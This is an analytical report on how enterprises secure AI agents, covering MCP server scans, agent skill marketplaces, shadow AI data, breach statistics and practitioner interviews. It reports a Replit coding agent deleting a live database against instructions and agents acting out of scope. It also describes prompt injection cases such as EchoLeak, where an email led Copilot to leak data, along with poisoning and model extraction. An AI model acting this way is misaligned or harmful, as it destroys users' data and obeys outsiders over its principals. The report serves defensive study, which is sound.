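For a company that buys its agents, the simplest explanation for the lack of trust labels and intent checks is that no one sells them. The review also covered 26 security plugins and tools, and none of those offered them either. A retailer that wanted trust labels would have to build and maintain working software based on a research design, however well the design did in tests, so it would be unfair to count that retailer as resisting a redesign.

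The zeros also depend partly on how the researchers defined their groups. They relied on public documentation and counted only mechanisms that involve the user. For example, they didn't count Salesforce's data labels inside its Einstein Trust Layer, because users can't see them. The review could also have missed an intent check that a vendor ran silently on its own servers.

The review describes what products offer, which may differ a great deal from how companies set them up. Cursor and GitHub's Copilot CLI both have approval features, but they also have a mode that skips approvals. A company that runs its agents in that mode has no runtime approval, even though its product offers it.

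### Exposed servers and tool connectors

Internet scans can find some of the systems that companies have set up badly. Several recent scans concern the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024 for connecting AI applications to tools and data. An MCP server is the connector on the tool's side. The retailer might put one in front of its order database so that the support agent can query it.

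*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live MCP servers on the public internet. Anyone could use the tools on 40.6% of them without logging in. Another 29.0% required a fixed key or token, and 30.5% used OAuth, a standard way for users to grant a program access to their accounts. The first version of the MCP standard did not require authentication for remote servers, and a March 2025 revision added OAuth, so some of the open servers may follow the early version.

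Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, so the 40.6% is not the share of companies that leave their data open. A demonstration server may reasonably have no login. But the selection also included a company's customer records, so real business systems are among the exposed ones.

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested 414 MCP servers in July 2026 and found that 91.8% lacked OAuth. A server without OAuth may still require another form of authentication, such as a key. In Zhou and colleagues' earlier scan, 69.6% of servers lacked OAuth, but more than two-fifths of those required a key or token. The two scans also found their servers in different ways, so the rise from 69.6% to 91.8% is weak evidence that practice got worse.

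Padilla also reports that 41.6% of 464 servers disappeared within about three days, which he attributes to developers putting servers online quickly, without a security review. He may be right, but a server that lasts three days is probably more often an experiment than part of a company's operations, and a scan that includes many experiments reveals less about enterprises. His tests did find 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report, so the servers weren't harmless as a group.

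Zhou and colleagues ran detailed tests on 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in the login process of every server. They excluded another 316 servers because strict enterprise access controls kept testers out. The finding therefore covers only servers the researchers could access, and it misses the companies most likely to follow the guidance.

Companies and individuals can also expose the model itself. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes a scan with the internet-mapping company Censys that found 175,108 hosts in 130 countries running Ollama, a program for running AI models on one's own computers. According to The Hacker News (2026), nearly half could call tools, and the hosts were on both home networks and cloud systems. Nobody knows how many belonged to enterprises.

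Scans also miss everything behind a company's firewall. If the retailer's connector sits on an internal network, no scan will find it, even if every employee can query every order without a password. A scan's count of exposed systems doesn't show what share of companies have one.

### Flaws in published agent skills

An agent skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent uses to do a particular task. The retailer's developer might download one that produces weekly refund reports. The skill runs with whatever access the agent has, so a bad skill can do as much damage as a bad agent.

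Studies of published skills disagree widely about how many are dangerous. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) collected 238,180 skills and compared the warnings that marketplaces attach to them. One marketplace's scanners flagged 46.8% of its skills, and another's flagged 6%. The researchers then checked whether the skills in 2,887 flagged cases fitted the software projects they came from. A skill that reads passwords, for example, looks suspicious on its own but is normal in a password manager. After this check, only 15 cases (0.52%) still came from suspicious projects.

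The 0.52% is a share of the flagged cases, not of all skills. A plausible project is also weaker evidence of safety than it may seem, because an attacker could take over an abandoned one and inherit its respectable history. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven abandoned projects that could be taken over this way, with 121 skills depending on them.

Holzbauer and colleagues report that *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) examined 31,132 skills collected in December 2025 and found a security vulnerability in 26.1% of them. Both this figure and the 0.52% can be correct, because a vulnerability may be an honest mistake.

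*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these studies, measures malice and capability separately in 6,309 listings scanned in July and August 2026. About one in twenty looked malicious or suspicious. Half showed evidence that they could run commands on the computer, 13% that they could reach passwords or other credentials, and seven in ten had at least one capability of this kind. AI models made the initial judgements, and the researchers have not yet reported how many of the threat verdicts human reviewers confirm. The researchers also read 140 supposedly harmless listings in full and found no missed threats.

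For a security team, the results on permissions matter more than the count of malicious skills. Only 770 of the 6,061 listings with readable headers, or 13%, declared any tools they would use, and 59% of those understated what the skill could do. Even an accurate declaration would not restrict the skill, because it only lets the agent use the listed tools without asking the user for confirmation. A company that wants least privilege therefore can't rely on the declaration and has to inspect the skill's files or limit the agent that loads them. Part of this problem comes from the skill format, which better staff training at the retailer would not change.

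Pandey and colleagues left out the most popular listings and those nobody uses, so their percentages don't describe a whole marketplace. None of these studies records which skills enterprises have installed, and a company that blocks outside skills isn't exposed to the marketplaces' problems.

### Network records of unapproved AI use

Netskope, a security company that monitors its customers' web traffic, can see which accounts employees use for AI. According to its 2026 Cloud and Threat Report, the share of AI users on personal accounts fell from 78% to 47% during 2025, while the share on accounts managed by their employer rose from 25% to 62%. By the end of the year, 9% used both. Companies evidently moved many people onto approved tools.

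Over the same period, however, the number of employees using AI apps tripled in the average organisation. The number using personal accounts therefore probably grew by about 80% (3 × 47/78 ≈ 1.8), even though their share fell from 78% to 47%. A CISO could truthfully report progress on shadow AI to the board even as more customer data went into personal accounts than before.

Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* draws on records from LayerX, a company Akamai recently bought. Its figure is also 47%, but this is the share of conversations that were not under a work email address, so heavy users count for more. Of the conversations that were under a work email address, 14.4% ran on a personal subscription. Including these, about 55% of all conversations took place outside a company licence.

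Verizon's 2026 annual breach report says that 45% of employees regularly use AI on company devices, "authorized or not", as quoted in Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026). Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), describes the 45% as use of unapproved shadow AI. But the report's wording also includes approved use, such as a support worker using the company's chatbot every day. The report also says that 67% of users reach AI services through non-corporate accounts. If that applies to the regular users, about 30% of all employees regularly use AI through such accounts.

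Even the account type is an imperfect sign of shadow AI. A small firm may let its staff use personal accounts, and an employee can register for a forbidden tool with a work email address. Traffic records show which account somebody used, but not the company's rules or the employee's reasons.

Netskope also reports that half of organisations have no enforceable data protection policy for AI apps, meaning one that software can apply to what employees upload. This is better evidence of an enforcement gap than most survey answers. Enterprises in general may do worse, since Netskope's customers have at least bought a product that could enforce such a policy. The average organisation detected 223 violations a month, but a company without an enforceable policy detects few or none, so a low count can mean that violations are going undetected.

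Knowing the danger does not always stop people from using AI tools unsafely. According to Akamai, news outlets reported in early 2026 that a US official had put internal documents from CISA, which helped write the guidance on agents, into a public AI tool. The documents were not classified, and no attacker was involved. An official at such an agency presumably had access to as much security advice as anyone, so ignorance of the risk is an unlikely explanation.

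### Three failures and what would have limited them

In July 2025 an AI coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, deleted a live database. The investor Jason Lemkin, who was building a business application there, had told the agent to make no more changes. Wang and colleagues trace the deletion to settings that gave the agent write access to live data during development work. Least privilege, which the official guidance recommends throughout, would have limited the agent to a test copy. The incident shows an enforcement gap, because no technical control enforced Lemkin's instruction.

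In response, Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones. This counts as a redesign, but software teams kept test and live systems apart long before AI agents existed. A change by the vendor also protects all its customers at once.

Zhou and colleagues found customer records on an MCP server that a company had meant for internal use. The server had no login, so anyone who could connect to it could query more than 5,000 records, including names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The researchers reported the problem to the affected party. They do not say that anyone stole the data.

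The server lacked authentication, which a company can usually add without rebuilding anything. The company could require a login or block outside connections to the server. Nobody has published how the mistake happened. A developer may not have known that the server was reachable from outside (a knowledge gap), or the company may have required logins on all internal services and never checked (an enforcement gap). The fix for this server is the same in both cases, but preventing similar mistakes depends on the cause.

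EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a user's email and files. Researchers at Aim Security disclosed it in June 2025. An outsider could send an employee an email that led Copilot to leak internal data without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers had been affected.

Of the three, EchoLeak comes closest to a design gap. Copilot handled a stranger's text together with the company's private documents, much as the retailer's agent combines a customer's email with its own instructions. A company using Copilot could have reduced the possible harm by limiting which files Copilot could search. OWASP's advice on prompt injection includes separating and labeling outside content, but only Microsoft could build that separation into the product, for example with trust labels.

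Three cases can't show how often each kind of failure occurs, particularly as one is a flaw with no known victims. Many incidents never become public. Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, describes a survey for the vendor Cequence Security in which 65% of 202 technology and security leaders said agents had acted beyond their intended scope, and 29% reported a measurable effect on the organisation. Even if those answers are accurate, "out of scope" could cover anything from an unwanted calendar entry to a deleted database.

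### IBM's breach study

Some of the most quoted numbers on AI incidents come from IBM's annual Cost of a Data Breach study. The Ponemon Institute interviews organisations that have had a breach, and IBM, which sells security products, sponsors and publishes the results. The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026. According to Emerging Europe's *Policy without control*, a close reading of the report, 21% of these organisations had a security incident involving an AI model or application, up from 13% a year earlier. Of those that did, 92% lacked proper access controls for AI.

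In the same edition, 68% had no finished policy for governing AI (35% had no policy at all and 33% were still writing one). Shadow AI played a part in 43% of security incidents, more than double the previous year's share, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. That increase is consistent with Netskope's traffic records if the number of people on personal accounts grew while their share fell. However, some of the change may come from sampling, because Ponemon draws a new sample of companies each year.

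IBM's *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report* found that 97% of organisations with an AI-related incident said they lacked proper access controls, a figure it called "staggering". These organisations made up 13% of the 600 in the study, or about 78. The 97% therefore describes roughly 76 organisations, and only two or three said they had proper controls.

Neither the 92% nor the 97% is enough to tell whether access controls prevent incidents. If nearly all companies lack the controls, nearly all companies with an incident will lack them too, even if the controls are useless. The share of companies with an incident that lack the controls has to be compared with the share of other companies that lack them.

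In the 2025 edition, 97% of organisations with an AI incident lacked controls. That figure is compatible with either a modest or a strong association between incidents and missing controls, depending on how many of the other organisations also lacked them. An odds ratio is one way to compare the two groups. The odds of lacking controls are the share that lacks them divided by the share that has them, so for organisations with an incident the odds were 97/3, or about 32. If 95% of the others also lacked controls, their odds would be 95/5, or 19, and the odds ratio would be 32/19, or about 1.7. That association would be modest, and with so few organisations in one group it could easily be chance. If only 60% of the others lacked controls, their odds would be 60/40, or 1.5, and the ratio would be about 22.

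For 2026 a rough comparison is possible, because Emerging Europe also reports that 40% of all the organisations applied access controls to AI models and data. Combining this with the other percentages gives approximate counts:

| | Lacked AI access controls | Had them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI incident | 116 | 10 | 126 |
| Breach without an AI incident | 245 | 231 | 476 |
| All | 361 | 241 | 602 |

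Of the organisations without controls, 32% had an AI incident, compared with 4% of those with controls. The odds of lacking controls were 116/10 among organisations that had an incident and 245/231 among those that didn't, so the odds ratio is about 11.

The ratio of 11 may be unreliable because the two percentages may not measure the same thing. The 92% concerns "proper" controls, and people whose AI system has just caused an incident are likely to judge their controls harshly. The 40% concerns whether an organisation applied any such controls. If only 25% of the organisations without an AI incident had proper controls by the stricter standard, their odds of lacking them would be 3 to 1, and the ratio would fall to about 4. Organisations that hardly use AI distort the ratio in the other direction. They have little reason to adopt controls and little chance of an AI incident, so they add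 to the group with neither and make controls look less useful than they are.

Ponemon's sample is also limited to organisations that had a breach, so it excludes any company whose controls kept all attackers out. Ponemon did not draw the sample at random, and its researchers believe it favours companies with mature security programmes. All the answers on AI governance are self-reported, so on this subject IBM's study has the same weaknesses as the surveys. It supports the already plausible view that AI access controls help, but it can't show how much.

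The two most common kinds of incident in the 2026 edition were misconfigured cloud systems and compromised connected applications or plugins, at 27% each. Ordinary security programmes already deal with both, so a CISO could reasonably cite these figures as a reason to extend existing tools rather than redesign. Prompt injection was less frequent but the second most expensive type, at $5.89 million per breach on average. It may also be undercounted, because most organisations in the IANS survey did not log and monitor prompts. A company that keeps no record of what its agent read will have trouble recognising a prompt injection afterwards.

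## What practitioners say in interviews

Surveys and scans can show that a company lacks a control, but seldom why. Interviewers can ask the people who would have had to build it what got in the way. Interviews are therefore good evidence about reasons and working conditions, but not about how common they are. Researchers usually stop when new interviews no longer raise new themes, which in this field has taken some 15 to 30 people. By then they have probably heard most of the usual reasons, but they can't tell what share of companies each one applies to. Interviewers rarely choose organisations at random, and even if they did, and 6 of 28 gave a certain answer, the true share could be anywhere from about 8% to 41%.

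### Early interviews about machine learning

The early studies dealt with adversarial machine learning, meaning attacks on a model through its inputs or its training data. One kind is data poisoning, where an attacker tampers with the training data. Another is evasion, where an attacker alters an input so that the model misjudges it, for example by adjusting a fraudulent insurance claim until a screening model passes it. The systems studied mostly classified or predicted things, and didn't take actions such as issuing refunds based on emails from strangers.

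For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed a model developer and a security specialist (sometimes the same person) at each of 28 organisations, ten of them in cybersecurity. All 28 considered AI security important to their business, but only 6 were ready to assign staff to it. Most also lacked suitable tools (22 of 25 organisations in the paper's findings, 25 of 28 in its introduction). The counts differ apparently because the introduction includes three government bodies that gave no satisfactory answer.

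For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 people at European companies with fewer than 200 employees and asked them to draw their systems and mark possible attacks. Two multinationals declined to take part after internal risk assessments. For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers recruited on the freelancing site Upwork. They left security out of the job advert to avoid attracting only people who already cared about it. Only one of the 21 had implemented a defence against adversarial machine learning attacks.

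Many interviewees worried more about ordinary attacks than about attacks on models. A security analyst told Siva Kumar and colleagues that the main threats were targeted phishing and malware, and that attacks on models looked "futuristic". Seven of the 15 people in the European study doubted that attackers had the motive or the ability. One, who worked on medical software, couldn't see what anybody would gain by fooling the model. Another, who ran a service that let the public upload images, didn't worry about poisoning because the service had seen little abuse.

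This ranking was reasonable for many companies at the time, but a company's report that it hasn't seen attacks on its models is weak evidence if it doesn't monitor for them. No participant in the study by Mink and colleagues reported doing so. One of the Europeans, who worked in cybersecurity, had seen criminals commit semi-automated fraud through gaps in AI systems, though the criminals probably didn't know that the research field existed. The ranking also makes less sense for an agent that reads email. A phishing email can now carry a prompt injection, so if phishing is the top threat, the risk to the retailer's support mailbox is part of it.

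Interviewees also expected suppliers to handle AI security. Many security analysts in the 2020 study assumed that popular programming libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch already protected models against attacks, and one customer of a cloud AI service expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. Siva Kumar and colleagues, who all worked for Microsoft, call this a mismatch between expectations and reality. In the European study, four people passed the responsibility to someone else, such as a client or another team.

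The expectation is partly right, as the suppliers' fixes after EchoLeak and the Replit deletion showed. But no supplier knows that the retailer wants a person to approve refunds above $50, or which orders a given customer may see. A company that leaves everything to its supplier will lack these controls, even if the supplier does its part well.

Several people told Mink and colleagues that no one was responsible for protecting models, or that it must be the job of the IT department, the web developers or the company's owner. Those who trained models often didn't know how others had collected the data, and at least one data engineer didn't know what the models would be. A data science manager in banking had never worked on a project with the company's security team, but relied on that team to stop any attack. The team's usual defences would not stop a client with legitimate access from extracting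 training data by sending the model carefully chosen queries.

This case involves two of the four gaps, a policy gap and a knowledge gap. Training the manager would help with the knowledge gap, but the company would still have to decide whose job it was.

The remaining reasons were practical. Participants said they would look for a ready-made software package or a feature of their cloud platform, but none of them knew of one. They found the academic papers hard to read and harder to apply. A defence contractor estimated that proper protection required three or four very expensive specialists. Others had project schedules too short to leave time for defences.

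Some defences also make a model less accurate, and participants disagreed about whether that was acceptable. One thought customers would accept it if the project would otherwise collapse. Another said a bank would not, because it loses money whenever its model is wrong. This objection does not come from ignorance, since the bank would have to change the model itself and pay for the change every day, even if no attack ever came.

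### Ignorance or low exposure

Early interviews offer some support for the common explanation that AI security is weak because practitioners don't know the threats. Only 5 of the 28 organisations in the 2020 study had working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and nearly half of the 21 people in the 2023 study had never heard of it. Some who had heard of it misunderstood it. One engineer believed that an attacker would first have to break into the company's internal systems, even though the company offered its models to outsiders through a public interface that an attacker could have used.

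But the 2023 figures also count against the explanation. Nearly half of the 21 participants didn't know about these attacks, so at least 11 did, and at least 10 of those had no defence. Formal training was also a poor guide to who understood the attacks. In the European study, a participant who reported no background in security correctly described how someone could copy the company's model by sending it 100,000 images and collecting the answers.

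Practitioners may also have had less to worry about than researchers assumed. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who worked directly with AI models or their data about what outsiders could access. In 71.6% of cases outsiders had no access to the training data, and in 48.1% they couldn't send the model any queries. The classic evasion attack, in which the attacker knows the model's internals and can submit inputs, was possible in 4.1% of cases, and a version that doesn't require inside knowledge in 34.6%. Grosse and colleagues suggest that the low concern in earlier studies may reflect this small attack surface.

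On this reading, the medical developer who saw no reason for an attack may have been right. But each of the six attacks the survey covered was possible at some companies. About 42% of the companies that kept their training data closed still took at least 1% of it from public sources, where an attacker could plant malicious data. The answers also cover only the attack routes that respondents knew about.

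Surprisingly, respondents' knowledge of AI security had no detectable relation to how open their systems were. Grosse and colleagues think that openness may depend on other factors, such as the business model or the industry. A company may be hard to attack only because its product is internal. Its staff are then right not to worry, but they may not start worrying when the company connects the model to the outside world.

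An agent that reads outside text is connected in this way. The survey didn't cover agents, and the researchers didn't share it with people who worked only with tools like ChatGPT, so what follows is an inference. Anyone with an email address can send input to the retailer's support agent. The attacker doesn't need to see the model's output, because a refund arriving in a bank account shows that the attack worked. If the agent uses a commercial model, the attacker can practise on the same model from an ordinary account.

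An agent that only employees can use may still be exposed to outsiders. EchoLeak let an outsider reach a company's Microsoft 365 Copilot by email, though the company would probably have said that outsiders couldn't query it. The low-exposure argument holds only for an agent that reads nothing but text written by trusted staff, and companies often want agents to read customer email, courier websites or downloaded documents.

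### Shadow AI at Australian infrastructure operators

For *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, interviewed 32 people between December 2025 and April 2026. The interviewees worked at 27 Australian operators of communications, energy, and water and sewerage systems. Most were executives or senior managers, and the researchers classed only one person's job as security and risk.

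People at all but one of the organisations reported shadow AI. Employees used public chatbots to draft reports, make sense of regulations, prepare presentations and write code. One interviewee estimated that 80% or 90% of staff did this, and another admitted writing a technical report this way. Interviewees mostly described it as a practical response to work pressure. Approved tools came late and cost money, while public ones were free or cheap and already on employees' phones. At one organisation, staff were used to ChatGPT by the time the policy arrived, and they kept using it. Some employees also took their executives' enthusiasm for AI as permission.

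The one organisation with no known shadow AI credited early and thorough blocking. This is the study's best evidence for blocking, but several other interviewees warned that blocked employees would turn to personal devices, which the employer cannot monitor. An employer that blocked everything could therefore report no shadow AI even if employees had moved to personal devices. These warnings are no better as evidence, because most of the interviewees who gave them were predicting what would happen if they blocked more.

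Every organisation blocked one product, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, following government advice. The advice named the product, and blocking it was easy. Most guidance on AI security is less specific and harder to follow, which fits the complaint that vague standards contribute to uneven practice.

More often, organisations let people use public tools and monitored what they did. One interviewee said the preference was "not to block, it's to monitor, to understand, to educate, and respond". One organisation's monitoring software, which looks for sensitive data leaving the network, raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. Others showed a warning before an employee opened a chatbot, or switched off risky features such as agents and left the rest on.

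These accounts complicate the survey results on enforcement. A company that chooses to monitor would count as having no enforcement at the point of action, just like a company that never thought about it. The first company says it monitors to keep the behaviour where it can see it. But monitoring does not prevent a leak, and by the time an alert reaches the security team, an outside company may already have the customer's address or the engineering drawing.

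Many operators offered an approved substitute, usually Microsoft Copilot, and some waited until it was available before restricting public tools. Interviewees thought this reduced shadow AI but didn't end it, especially where staff found the approved tool less capable or harder to get. Netskope's network records are consistent with this. For the retailer, this suggests giving support staff a good drafting tool before blocking the chatbots they use now, and expecting some to keep using the chatbots anyway.

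Nearly all the organisations also relied on culture and training. Managers didn't want to seem dictatorial or discourage experiments, and they treated most incidents as chances to teach. The training usually explained which data was sensitive but rarely mentioned shadow AI. An employee could learn that customer records are confidential without learning whether the company allows personal chatbot accounts.

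Interviewees repeatedly justified this lenient approach by saying that nothing terrible had happened. The known incidents included uploads of engineering drawings and one privacy breach involving code that contained personal information. Some interviewees judged severity mainly by whether customer data had leaked. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues object that, for a utility, operational details can matter more. A drawing of a pumping station contains no customer data but could help a saboteur. They also argue that each harmless incident makes the next one seem more normal. This is plausible, but they interviewed each organisation about only one point in time, so their study can't show a standard slipping.

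Suppliers also switched on AI features inside approved products without much notice, and security teams learned of them afterwards. One interviewee described AI analysis that could reveal a colleague's pay without breaking any access rule. The permissions were presumably too broad before the AI arrived, but few people would have searched thousands of files by hand. An organisation can fix this by tightening access to the files, a standard application of least privilege, but that may take a lot of work if years of documents sit in shared folders.

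No interviewee reported shadow agents. They described unapproved AI use as chat, with a person reading every answer. This is mildly reassuring, but if one operator in twenty had a shadow agent, a random sample of 27 would still contain none about a quarter of the time. Senior managers could also easily miss shadow agents. Some said that administrators could install anything, and one did not learn that employees were building their own systems for searching internal documents until the employees wanted to share them.

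### Security staff who use AI for defence

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch for attacks and respond to them. The study is about using AI for defence, so it is only indirect evidence about how companies protect a product like the support agent. It is still relevant because a model that reads suspicious emails and network logs also needs protection, since attackers can write some of what it reads.

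Participants recommended many safeguards that they didn't use. Nearly all of them mentioned retrieval-augmented generation, which looks up relevant internal documents and gives them to the model with each question, but only one used it. Many proposed fine-tuning, which means training a model further on their own data, but none had done it. Almost all thought running models on their own computers would prevent data leaks, yet 19 of the 25 reported using commercial cloud services.

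Participants named fine-tuning as an ideal remedy but said they lacked the data, money or expertise for it, and one called it disproportionate. This doesn't mean they rejected a practical remedy. Retrieval and fine-tuning mainly make a model's answers more accurate. Neither would reliably stop a prompt injection, and retrieval could introduce one if an attacker had written one of the documents.

Most of the safeguards teams used came from their existing routines. Experienced colleagues checked the model's output, much as they would check a junior analyst's. One company already gave each customer a separate server, so its AI tools were separated by customer too. That separation limits what a misled model can reach far better than a filter would. The reliance on existing routines resembles the pattern in Zeltser and Yu's survey, where general-purpose tools came first.

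Human review may be less durable. One manager expected people to skip a check once the tool had been right often enough, then skip it again, until the model was making decisions nobody had chosen to give it. A few participants admitted they didn't always verify answers. The same could happen with the retailer's refund approvals.

Staff disagreed about how much to automate. Several analysts wanted a person to make the decisions, while the CISOs stressed that there were too many alerts to handle without automation. One analyst argued for letting the AI lock suspicious accounts, because an administrator can undo a mistaken lock the next day. The official guidance on agents similarly recommends classifying actions by how reversible they are. A CISO asked whether the analyst, the manager or the vendor is responsible when the model makes a mistake. The interviews left that question open, as the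 earlier studies had.

Many participants were adopting AI despite these worries because they felt they had to. Rivals were investing, attackers were using AI, and one engineer called the pressure immense. The study probably overstates this willingness, since Thurner and colleagues advertised it as being about language models and excluded three applicants who had never used one. Teams that had considered the technology and rejected it were unlikely to take part. Still, the interviews show how a team can understand a risk and accept it, leaving the safeguards for later.

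Ignorance of prompt injection was not the main problem in this group. Many participants brought up attacks on models unprompted, though the researchers had left them out of their prepared list of risks. One red teamer had already found a Copilot configuration that exposed the salaries of all employees. Another wanted response plans written for attacks on language models. These participants knew the threat much better than the data scientists of 2023, but the two groups do different jobs, so the comparison can't show that awareness has risen over time.

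### What they said about rebuilding

The interviews mainly covered threats, defences and everyday use, and touched on redesign only in passing. Thurner and colleagues came closest to asking about it when they had each participant draw an ideal workflow built around a language model. Participants who already used a language model at work often drew their existing workflow. They may have been satisfied with it, or they may have found it easier to draw than to invent a replacement during a 90-minute interview.

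In the Australian interviews, participants gave some practical reasons for being slow to adopt AI. One operator had databases from the 1980s. Others planned their spending in cycles of four or five years, so an unforeseen project might have to wait for the next cycle. The same databases and budgets would constrain any attempt to rebuild a system for security.

An engineer in the security operations study said many customers had bought security products that didn't work together, weren't configured properly, or had never been deployed. Such a company would have to get its existing tools working before it could extend them to cover AI.

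## Whether awareness and training change practice

Teaching staff how attackers can exploit an AI system makes the system safer only if three things happen, which people often treat as one. Training has to raise knowledge, knowledge has to raise concern, and concern has to change what the company deploys. The retailer's developer might take a course on prompt injection and forget it within months. She might remember it but decide that nobody would bother to attack a support mailbox. Or she might worry about an attack but have no authority over the payment system.

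A course can lose developers at each step between remembering the lesson and acting on it. Suppose 80% of developers remember the lesson, half of those see it as a problem for their own product, and a third of those change something. The course then changes practice for about 13% of them, but a provider that tests only their memory would report 80%.

### What people learn

There is good evidence that security training raises knowledge, at least for a while. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier research, much of it laboratory work with students, in which people scored higher on security quizzes after training. The gains faded, disappearing after four or five months in some studies and after one month in another. Staff trained once a year may therefore spend most of the year without the benefit.

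Studies of teaching about AI security are smaller and mostly measure opinions. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, gave 15 students at Carnegie Mellon University two capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles that reveal a hidden code when solved. In the easier one, students fed sentences to a small text classifier until it was at least 80% confident on six test cases. In the harder one, they had to poison the training data of a bakery's chatbot so that it mistook one cookie for another product. Twelve students solved the easier puzzle, but nobody solved the harder one, the only one that involved an attack.

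After the exercise, more students disagreed with the statement that machine learning and security are unrelated, but slightly fewer agreed that such puzzles are a good way to learn about security. The researchers had advertised for "security or CTF enthusiasts", and 14 of the 15 students had used these puzzles before. The exercise may hold the attention of people who already like security, but it had no comparison group or test of knowledge, so it can show little else.

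*Aware but Unprepared* (2025) comes closer to measuring practice. Students wrote code for encryption and for running system commands, with an AI assistant available, and neither assignment mentioned security. The researchers ran two automated checkers over the code and then gave the students the results. This can reveal whether students who say they distrust AI-generated code submit flawed code anyway. However, the study ended with a voluntary survey that asked again how much they trusted such code, and students who report more caution won't necessarily write safer code the next time.

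*TrainShield* (2026) describes a tool that shows employees a short lesson, written by a language model, when something risky happens on their computer. Eighteen people, including colleagues from the university's computer science department, tried it for about two weeks and rated it favourably. The lessons covered general cybersecurity, and the researchers relied on the testers' own impressions of whether the tool worked.

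### From knowledge to concern

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners about attacks such as data poisoning and model theft. The 40 who said they knew about adversarial machine learning were more concerned than the rest about the real attacks in the questionnaire. They were no more concerned about an attack the researchers had made up, so they apparently weren't just more worried about everything. Practitioners with more general knowledge of machine learning were more concerned about only two of the attacks.

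The survey can't show that knowledge caused the concern. Grosse and colleagues call it a chicken-and-egg problem, since people who are already worried have a reason to learn more. Respondents also rated their own knowledge. Nine people declined after seeing the questionnaire because they felt they knew too little or that the topic didn't concern them, so the least aware practitioners are probably missing.

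In the other half of the Carnegie Mellon study, Kakkad and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals. They report that concern about attacks on models was associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning, and they recommend more security education for machine learning engineers. These data don't support the recommendation, though it may be sensible.

Their measure of concern appears to be a question about how relevant security is to machine learning. One of the seven people with a security education chose "extremely relevant" and the other six chose "moderately relevant". Three of the five people without a security education chose "extremely relevant". If anything, the people with a security education were less likely to give the strongest answer.

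The statistics also contain a mistake. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, asks how often chance alone would produce a result at least as unlikely as the observed one. Kakkad and colleagues calculated the probability of the exact observed table and left out the other tables that are equally or less likely. Adding them gives quite different results:

| Background compared with concern | Figure in the paper | Full test, recalculated |
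|---|---|---|
| Education in security | 0.035 | 0.07 |
| Work experience in security | 0.017 | 0.80 |
| Education in privacy | 0.001 | 0.73 |
| Education in machine learning | 0.056 | 0.07 |

None of these values is below the usual threshold of 0.05, and education in machine learning does as well as education in security. The machine learning row is less certain because the appendix labels its table inconsistently. The privacy figure is also miscalculated, since the formula printed in the paper gives 0.18.

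Even a correct analysis of 12 people could show very little. They came from a conference for women in cybersecurity and a message board for the university's alumni, so they were not a random sample. Five of the 12 had come across a security vulnerability in a machine learning project. A random sample with the same result would still leave the true share anywhere from about 15% to 72%.

### From concern to defences

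The 2022 survey also asked which of seven protective measures, such as documentation, fail-safe plans and incident response, each respondent's organisation had. The number of measures was related to whether the respondent had seen somebody circumvent an AI system, how likely the respondent thought an attack was, and how long the organisation had been using AI. Company size made no detectable difference.

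The paper's results support training more than its abstract suggests. Respondents who knew about attacks on models also reported more protective measures, and a difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0024). The abstract mentions only exposure and expected risk as influences on defences, which could leave the impression that knowledge makes people worry but doesn't lead them to act.

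But that link has other possible explanations. Someone who knows the subject may notice more of the measures their employer already has. Organisations with long experience of AI may also have both more measures and better-informed staff, and Grosse and colleagues couldn't rule this out because they tested knowledge separately from the other factors. The measures were also general, so the retailer could have excellent documentation and an incident plan while its support agent still obeyed instructions in a customer's email. In the interviews by Mink and colleagues, knowing about such attacks rarely led to a defence.

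### Trials of phishing training

Much stronger evidence on whether training changes behaviour comes from simulated phishing, in which an employer sends its staff fake malicious emails and shows a short lesson to anyone who clicks the link. Ho and colleagues analysed an eight-month trial in 2023 at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system. It randomly divided 19,789 employees into five groups. Four groups got different lessons, either a fixed page or an interactive exercise, with either general advice or advice about the email they had just fallen for. The control group saw only an error page. Each employee received one fake email a month, from a set of ten.

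Averaged over the ten emails, about 14% of the control group clicked, compared with about 12% of the trained groups, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. After adjustment for the choice of email and other factors, the odds of clicking were 9.5% lower for trained staff, with a 95% range of 5% to 14%. The effect is therefore probably real, but it is small. If an attacker emailed 20 employees and each decided independently, the chance of at least one click would be about 95% without the training and 92% with it.

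The choice of email made a far bigger difference. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a notice about resetting an Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. By the end, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

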